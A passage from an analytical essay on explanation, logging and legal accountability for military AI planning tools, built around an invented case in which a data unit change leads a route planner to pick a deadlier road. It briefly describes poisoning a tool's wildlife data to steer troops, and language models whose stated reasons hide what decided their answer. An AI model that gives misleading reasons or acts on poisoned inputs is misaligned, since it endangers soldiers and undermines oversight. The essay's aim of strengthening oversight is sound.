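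The last of these applies much better to Route B than to a traffic accident. The family would probably lose even if Congress abolished the *Feres* rule, because the act separately excludes claims arising from combatant activities in time of war.

Suing the software company has been more promising since the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan built a bomb with tools from his workplace and set it off on the base, permanently injuring Winston Hencely, a soldier who had stopped to question him. Hencely sued Fluor for negligent supervision. The court held, by six votes to three, that federal law did not block his suit, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he sued over.

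The judgment also restates a test from an earlier case about a helicopter's escape hatch. A supplier has a defence against claims about a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. If the Army had specified a weight of 1 for each breeding pair and the supplier had warned it about the consequences, the family could not sue over the weight. If the contract did not say how the software should handle a change of units, the supplier would have a much weaker defence, though a court would still have to decide whether the supplier had been negligent.

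The supplier would then probably blame the wildlife agency for changing the data and the battalion for approving the route. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the dissenting judges in *Hencely* similarly feared that Fluor would blame the military, which would lead courts to examine how the government had assessed the risks of employing the bomber. A lawsuit against a company could be a bereaved family's only way to get a judge to ask about the birds.

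No court has considered a case like the marsh, so the table gives only the likeliest answers.

| What the family asks | Britain, after *Smith* | United States, under *Feres* |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the commander approve Route B? | Possible if he or she decided beforehand and in safety, with great deference | Not in a suit against the government |
| Why did nobody check the change in the feed? | Probably the strongest claim | Perhaps in a suit against the supplier |
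| Who decided what a bird was worth? | Difficult if a minister decided, easier if a programmer did | Perhaps in a suit against the supplier, if the Army did not set the weight |

### Who is to blame when nobody decided

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could control or predict it. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its makers nor its operators can, and there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, commanders do not control its choice, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires somebody who can answer for the deaths.

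Route B involves a more ordinary gap. The marsh tool did not learn anything, and a person approved its recommendation. But each party has an excuse. The agency changed its own data, the maintainers received no notice, the programmer chose a weight that worked with the old figures, and the commander approved the only route on the screen. Showing the commander the expected deaths would have removed only the commander's excuse.

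One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for choosing to use a tool. A commander who orders an artillery barrage close to friendly troops can't predict where each shell will land, but knows that a few may fall short and is responsible for taking that risk. Similarly, a general who adopts a planning tool after tests have shown that it fails once in a thousand marches answers for those failures. This reply works well for the kinds of failure that the tests measured, but less well for the marsh, where nobody had tested what would happen if the feed changed. Soldiers can also learn from it why the army uses the tool, but not why they are on this particular road.

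Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries that the blame will fall on the nearest human. She calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the person takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light went out when a valve received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators took much of the early blame.

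An explanation could make it easier to blame a commander. If the screen had displayed "800 breeding pairs", the supplier could say that the commander had all the information and approved the route anyway. That would be unfair to someone who had three minutes to decide and no survey of the marsh. The majority in *Smith* offers some protection, since it said that it is harder to find a person in the field at fault the more that earlier high-level decisions constrain them.

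### Officers who stop judging

Opaque advice may also change the officers who use it, an effect that Ringquist and Thompson (2026) call "moral deskilling" in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. Both teach at the U.S. Army's staff college, and they take their argument from Aristotle, who held that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating about particular cases. An officer who defers to software every day forms a habit of deferring, so even a tool that makes better decisions than its users could weaken their ability to see what matters morally in a situation. Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose the tools, and they think an officer who routinely ignores useful ones may lack prudence.

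This account of how judgement could decay is plausible, but it does not show that officers' judgement has decayed. Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israel's use of AI in Gaza but do not try to assess whether it deskilled the leaders involved. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

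If the AI did cause the doctors' skill to decline, explanations may not solve the problem. The software marked each suspicious spot on the screen, where the doctor could check it at once, and the doctors apparently still lost skill. Military staffs may need regular practice at planning without AI, which they will have to do anyway whenever the enemy jams the network. Explanations could still help officers learn from the tool, because an officer who sees why it rejected a road can compare that reason with their own judgement.

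### Logs instead of explanations

Boothby thinks the main difference between human and machine mistakes is that investigators can understand a person's errors and learn from them, but may never find out what went wrong in an AI system, or may find out too late. This overstates how well investigators can understand human errors, since people often misreport their own motives, but an inquiry into a staff's plan also has the staff's papers. Lord Hope wrote that much would depend on "where, when and by whom the operational decisions were taken" and on what choices those people had. A tool that kept a good log could supply much of this information. The log entries below are invented.

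| Logged item | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the wildlife feed | 6 | 7 |
| Weight on a breeding pair | 1 | 1 |
| "Pairs" lost on Route A | 400 | 800 |
| Route ranked first | A | B |
| Shown to the commander | "Route A" | "Route B" |

An investigator could rerun Tuesday's problem with Monday's wildlife data. Route A would win with the lower score, 660 points to 690, which would prove that the new feed had changed the recommendation. An explanation displayed on Tuesday could not have proved this, because an explanation describes one run of the tool, while a log lets an investigator compare several.

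Logs are even more valuable with language models, whose stated reasons may omit what decided the answer. The log would need to include the full instructions, the model's exact version and its settings. Because such a model can answer the same question differently each time, the investigator would have to run it repeatedly. Suppose it recommended Route B in 60 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 when a sentence about protected species was removed from the instructions. That sentence probably led to the recommendation, whatever reasons the model had given. The investigator could not run this test if the supplier had withdrawn the old version, so the army would need a right to keep a copy.

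A log is therefore probably better evidence for an inquiry than an explanation is. But it doesn't help the company commander stuck on a blocked road, who needs to know the reason that morning. It also can't show whether the battalion commander understood the risk or would have accepted it, unless he or she wrote that down at the time.

Some officers will dislike keeping such records. Lord Hope himself thought it "of paramount importance" that the threat of litigation should not impede active operations. That is a reason for courts to be restrained in judging commanders, but the log could also clear a commander whose screen had shown only "Route B". If the log fell into enemy hands, it could reveal how a force chooses its roads. An army can deal with this risk by encrypting the log and storing a copy away from the front.

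Access to the record may matter more to families than its quality. Hencely could cite the Army's own report, which had found Fluor primarily responsible for the attack. If the army classified the marsh log and let no independent investigator read it, the family of a soldier killed on Route B might never learn that Route A had been an option.

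## Writing an explanation requirement that can be checked

The rules the army works under partly determine whether that family ever hears of Route A. Governments and international bodies have adopted many texts on military AI, and most mention understanding, transparency or explanation. In the marsh case, it matters whether the army has to obey a text, whether the text covers advice on routes or only weapons, and who has to explain what to whom. On a plain reading, none of the main texts clearly entitles the battalion commander to know why the tool recommended Route B. An army that wants its commanders to know this will have to write its own rule, in terms that an inspector can check.

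### The American texts

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and they apply to planning software as well as weapons. One of them, traceability, calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates. An officer who had taken a good course on the marsh tool would probably meet this standard without knowing why it recommended Route B in a particular case.

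A Pentagon memo of 2021 added six tenets for building AI responsibly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The group that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to show how common such gaps are, and some were at an early stage. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, so a team can fall short of them without breaking a rule.

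Directive 3000.09 does bind the department. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but it governs weapon systems, and a route planner is not one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of steps leading to a strike as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive might cover the target lists that Maven produces, but it still would not cover the choice of a road.

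In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published it since.

The memorandum itself contains no duty to explain. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the marsh tool would meet much of this standard. Engineers can steer it by changing the weights, and it reliably does the arithmetic they set. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it, which would have helped only if somebody had been watching the outcomes. The memorandum also requires contracts or other means to stop any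 company from making material changes, without the government's knowledge and approval, to a system that the forces depend on. This protects well against unannounced software updates, but it would not cover the change from pairs to birds if a government agency supplied the wildlife data. A classified annex may add duties that the public cannot see.

By contrast, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes AI agents for campaign planning one of its leading projects, calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. That board could set aside a duty to explain that existed only in department policy.

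The Pentagon is stricter about computer code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve any change AI makes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. If AI had helped to write the marsh tool, the Army would have to record which model its developers used, but no comparable public rule requires a record of why the finished tool recommended Route B for a battalion.

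### Britain's directive

Britain comes closest to a binding rule on planning advice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to all the ministry's staff and uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. It explicitly covers software that develops courses of action. Relevant individuals must appropriately understand a system's outputs as well as the system itself, and designers must give them the means to do so. A recommendation of Route B is an output, so this requirement covers it.

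The directive then weakens much of this. It accepts that explaining an individual decision in human terms may be impossible, and adds: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." A project team could conclude from this that the commander needs only the tool's test results. Where AI gives advice, the team "should" identify alternative sources of information, but this is not compulsory. In the marsh case, doing so might have led an officer to the survey. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the added risk. A cover note describes the whole document as an "aiming point or ideal end state".

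In the marsh case, JSP 936's rule on data is more useful than its rule on understanding. Teams must keep all data that influences an AI's output under configuration management, which means controlling and recording changes to it. A switch from pairs to birds would have needed approval. But the rule appears in a passage on data for machine learning, so a team could argue that it does not cover the daily feed of an ordinary optimiser.

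JSP 936 could also be the reason the formula includes birds. It tells teams that assess a system's effects on people to consider minimising both unnecessary physical harm and damage to the environment. It does not rank these aims, so a conscientious programmer would have to invent the numbers for weighing one against the other.

The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*. The Knowledge Tree is an online training tool made with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. Its *Case Study* concerns software that recommends tactical decisions and frees several staff officers' posts. The case study advises developers to flag uncertain data, present alternative courses of action, quantify the risks and give a clear rationale. The marsh commander needed almost exactly this, but the case study is meant to start discussions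 among project teams and is not binding.

### International commitments

The main international texts are broader than the American directive and weaker than the British one.

| Text | Binding on armies? | Reaches planning advice? | What people should understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | No, a political commitment | Yes | AI applications in general, to an "appropriate" degree |
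| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | No | Yes, it mentions decision support | A system's capabilities and limits, for those who use it or approve its use |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul (2024) | No | Yes | The outputs, which personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI (2024 and 2025) | No | Yes, in general terms | Nothing specific about a recommendation |
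| EU AI Act (2024) | Not for purely military uses | No | Nothing |

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) lists NATO's six principles, which include "explainability and traceability". The principle does not specify whether a battalion commander should receive an explanation or what it should contain. The Seoul text is closer to what the commander needs, because it concerns outputs. It came from the second REAIM summit on the responsible use of AI in the military. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

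The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the advice of high-risk AI systems. For example, if a bank refuses someone a loan on such a system's advice, that person can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. The act excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so a soldier on Route B would have to rely on national law.

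The ICRC's call for users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output is more demanding than any of these, but it is not binding and mainly concerns the use of force. The ICRC does urge particular caution with tools that recommend courses of action. It also warns that when software merges many steps into one output, the user may be left to judge only whether to trust the system, which is the position of the commander who sees only "Route B".

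Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, gives a reason so many of these texts stop at general understanding: armed forces are more willing to ensure that their own operators understand a system than to let outsiders evaluate it, and they prefer voluntary measures. She asks whether a commander would need to know how every part of a system connects. A commander deciding on a route surely would not, but a rule has to say what the commander does need to know.

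### Choices for whoever writes the rule

A rule that covered only "AI" would lead to arguments about whether the marsh tool, which adds up three numbers, counts as AI. A rule that covered any software for ranking troop movements would avoid them. But checking all 200 of a shift's recommendations, at five minutes a table, would take nearly 17 hours. Suppose that an intelligence officer marks the ground within reach of enemy weapons, without using the tool's own casualty estimates, and that 20 of the 200 marches cross it. Checking those 20 takes 100 minutes. Checking one in twenty of the other 180, at random, adds nine tables and 45 minutes, and gives the headquarters some chance of finding a dangerous road that the officer missed. The total is about two and a half hours of a ten-hour shift, which is a lot of time but possible.

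People in different roles need different information. The officer who approves the march needs to know the consequences of each route. The company commander on the road needs one sentence on why the battalion avoided the obvious alternative. The engineers need to hear about changes in the data before anyone uses the new data. Müller and colleagues, who write about decisions to go to war, argue that discussions of military AI neglect the integrators, the people who fit a system into an existing organisation and translate between its developers and its users. Nobody did this job at the marsh. A rule should therefore name the person the wildlife agency must tell when the data change.

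The explanation should consist of figures the program has calculated, in ordinary units such as deaths, hours and breeding pairs. If a rule required only "reasons", a supplier could satisfy it with a fluent paragraph from a language model. The figures must also cover any option excluded by a hard limit. Under the 250-pair limit, a table of permitted routes would have shown only B once the count doubled.

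An army cannot force an officer to think for five minutes, but it can forbid a headquarters to issue the order before five minutes have passed. Some delay has a military precedent. The ICRC cites U.S. Army guidance on "tactical patience", which means slowing down to reduce civilian casualties. In an emergency the officer should be free to act at once, but the exception needs to cover only the wait. The software can still display the table, because it has already done the arithmetic. The exception should apply only when waiting would put soldiers in greater danger, not when a headquarters is merely busy, and the officer should have to record the reason afterwards.

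Waivers need an end date and must be reported to someone outside the chain of command, or a temporary exception can become normal practice. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a statutory text that requires notification of waivers from the American rules on autonomous weapons, provides a model. A similar duty for planning tools would tell legislators how many waivers a defence minister had granted, though it would not stop the minister from granting them.

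### Secrecy and box-ticking

Marijan notes that too much information about how a system works may show an attacker how to poison its data. An enemy who learned that a tool accepts the loss of one soldier to protect 100 breeding pairs might report false nests along the road it wanted a battalion to avoid. This is a good reason to keep the weights off the radio and out of vehicles near the front. Müller and colleagues draw the lesson that forces should transmit as little as possible from a case in 1943, when the Japanese relied on their codes and transmitted the full itinerary of Admiral Yamamoto's flight. The Americans decrypted it and shot him down.

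But the risk of leaks doesn't justify hiding the table from the commander who approves the march. That commander already knows when the battalion will leave and by which road, which would be far more useful to an enemy than the value the table assigns to a bird. If the casualty estimate depends on classified intelligence, the screen can show the estimate without the method behind it.

Suppliers have trade secrets, and JSP 936 requires teams to take intellectual property into account. When teams cannot provide full visibility, it recommends other ways of achieving understanding. For a rule like this one, the army needs only the rates at which the tool trades one outcome for another. A tester can find these without the supplier's code or help, so a supplier protects very little by refusing to disclose the weights. The tester invents two routes of equal length, where the first causes one more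 expected death than the second but spares some pairs of birds. The tester then raises the number of pairs spared until the tool switches to the first route. The marsh tool would switch once that number passed 100, which shows that it gives one expected death the same weight as 100 pairs.

If the tester typed the figures in by hand, the test would still give 100 after the agency changed its feed. Testing with figures from real nesting sites through the live feed would reveal the fault, because the tool would switch at 50 pairs.

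Box-ticking is probably the most serious of these problems. The tenets in the Pentagon's memo are sensible but achieve little because nobody has to meet them. A detailed rule can also fail, because officers can click through even a good table without reading it. Braga and colleagues propose measuring how long people take to approve recommendations in exercises and how often they override them. They treat both as costs of human oversight, but the same figures can also show when the review is a formality. If officers usually approve in eight seconds, they aren't reading a table that takes five minutes to check. The override rate is harder to interpret, since a low one could mean that the officers are careless or that the tool is good.

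### A specimen requirement

The text below is an invented example for a brigade. Its numbers, including the five minutes, are starting points that an army should adjust after trying them.

1. This rule covers any software that ranks options for moving troops, if any option crosses ground that the intelligence officer has marked as dangerous. It also covers one in twenty other recommendations, chosen at random.
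2. Before the operation, the brigade commander approves every weight and limit, stated as a trade: for example, "one more expected death for every 100 breeding pairs spared". The approval lapses if anybody changes the formula, or the source or units of any data.
3. With each recommendation, the screen shows up to four options, including at least one that differs substantially from the recommended one. For each option it gives the expected deaths, the time and the other consequences in ordinary units, beside the last figures that a person confirmed and their date. It also shows any option with fewer expected deaths that a limit has excluded, and names any single consideration whose removal would change the choice.
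4. The headquarters issues no order until the approving officer has had this screen for five minutes. If waiting would put soldiers in greater danger, the officer may act at once and must record the reason within 24 hours.
5. The headquarters keeps the data, the software version, the screen and the approval for seven years. Each week an officer from outside the headquarters rechecks a random sample.
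6. Only the head of the army may waive this rule, for one named tool and no more than 90 days. He or she must report every waiver to the legislature's defence committee.

The seven-year period in the fifth clause would be longer than Britain's six-year limit on claims. The second clause will be unpopular, because few brigade commanders would want to sign a statement that a soldier is worth 100 pairs of birds. But the tool cannot rank the routes without some such figure, and it should not use one that nobody with authority is willing to sign.

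The rule can apply to learned models and language models too, because it does not require an explanation of how the software works inside. An army would need a separate program to estimate deaths and hours for these models. A model with no separate wildlife term might also have to be run again without the wildlife data to show whether the data changed its choice. A supplier that could not provide even this could still sell its tool for supply runs on safe roads, if the army chose to exempt those runs from the random checks.

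### The specimen at the marsh

The first safeguard, approval of the weights, might have prevented the harm before anyone noticed a fault. With the doubled counts, the tool chooses Route B only if its weights set a soldier equal to less than about 185 breeding pairs. Approving the programmer's figure of 100 pairs would therefore not have prevented the harm, but a brigade commander who thought that far too low and insisted on 1,000 would have kept the battalion on Route A, even without knowing that the count was about to double.

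The same clause cancels the approval when the units change, but this works only if a person or the software detects the change. If the feed carried a label that changed from "pairs" on Monday to "individuals" on Tuesday, the software could detect that and stop. Without a label, the clause would depend on a message from the agency, which sent none in this case.

The battalion commander would then see this screen on Tuesday:

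| | Route A | Route B (recommended) | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected soldiers killed | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Breeding pairs lost, today's data | 800 | 40 | 430 |
| Breeding pairs lost, last confirmed (2 May) | 400 | 20 | 215 |
| Hours | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice without the wildlife figures | Chosen | | |

A careful officer would notice that the wildlife losses had doubled on every route. The date matters because comparing today's figures only with yesterday's would reveal the fault for just one day. By Wednesday, yesterday's figure for Route A would also be 800. If the battalion had just arrived and nobody had confirmed a figure for this marsh, the third row would be empty, and the officer would have to find a survey or ask for one.

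This check would miss smaller errors. If the feed overstated every count by 10%, Route A would score 700 and Route B 692, so the tool would still send the battalion down the shelled road. The screen would show 440 pairs on Route A beside a confirmed 400, and hardly anyone would question that. But the first row would show six expected deaths against two, so an officer who never suspected the wildlife data could still refuse the trade. This is the main reason for putting deaths at the top of the table.

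The table gives much less protection when the casualty estimate is wrong. Suppose the bird data are correct, but the tool has the enemy guns in last month's positions and so expects two deaths on Route B instead of six. Route B then scores 290 against 660 for Route A, and the screen shows Route B as equally safe and sparing 380 pairs of birds. Here the table would make a bad route more persuasive. Only an officer who had mapped the guns from newer reports would catch the mistake.

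The weekly recheck would come too late for Tuesday's battalion, but it could protect other units even if no one died. If the march got through without losses, there would be no inquiry and no grieving family to ask questions. An outside officer who drew that march in the sample could still find that the wildlife figures had doubled and warn every other unit that used the same feed.

### Planting a fault in an exercise

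An inspector can check from the records whether a headquarters displayed the table and waited five minutes. To find out whether the table helps officers, the inspector has to give them a bad recommendation and see what they do. JSP 936 already calls for training that includes unusual cases that strain people and software, and a deliberately bad recommendation would fit easily into that training.

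The marsh would make a suitable exercise. The inspector recruits 60 officers, assigns them at random to two groups of 30 and doubles the wildlife counts in a copy of the tool. One group sees "Route B, score 710" and the other sees the table. All the officers have the same map, marsh survey and time limit, as well as other work to do. The inspector decides beforehand that, to count as catching the fault, an officer must withhold approval and ask for a check that would reveal the wrong count.

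Suppose that 9 of the 30 officers with the score catch the fault and 21 of the 30 with the table do. (These figures are invented.) The rates are 30% and 70%, a gap of 40 percentage points. With groups this small, some of the gap could be luck. The usual rough formula for a 95% interval is:

gap ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The square root is 0.118, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.23, so the interval runs from about 17 to 63 percentage points. The whole interval is above zero, which is good evidence that the table helped these officers with this fault. But the interval is wide, so the army should not promise a 40-point improvement. The result also does not show that the table is good enough, because 9 of the 30 officers who had it still missed the fault.

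The inspector should also give both groups a sound recommendation. If 18 of the 30 officers with the table sent that back too, the table would have made them suspicious of every recommendation, and their success with the planted fault would be much weaker evidence that the table helps officers find faults.

Officers who reject Route B only because six deaths are too many should be counted separately from those who find the fault. They have protected the battalion, but the next unit to use the feed would still be in danger. An army would want both counts, because a display could do well on one and badly on the other.

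The faults must also vary. If every exercise features doubled birds, officers will learn to look at the birds. The inspector could move the guns, use an old map or swap the casualty figures for two routes. Some faults should be impossible to detect from the table alone, to test whether officers still check other sources when the screen looks convincing. After each exercise, the inspector has to tell the officers what was wrong and remove the altered copy so that a planted fault never reaches a real operation.

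The nine officers who had the table and still missed the fault are worth interviewing. If most of them ran out of time or never reached the row of confirmed figures, the army can move that row higher in the table or give officers fewer marches to approve. If they saw that the count had doubled and approved Route B anyway, a better table is unlikely to help, and the headquarters should have a second person check the data before the tool runs.
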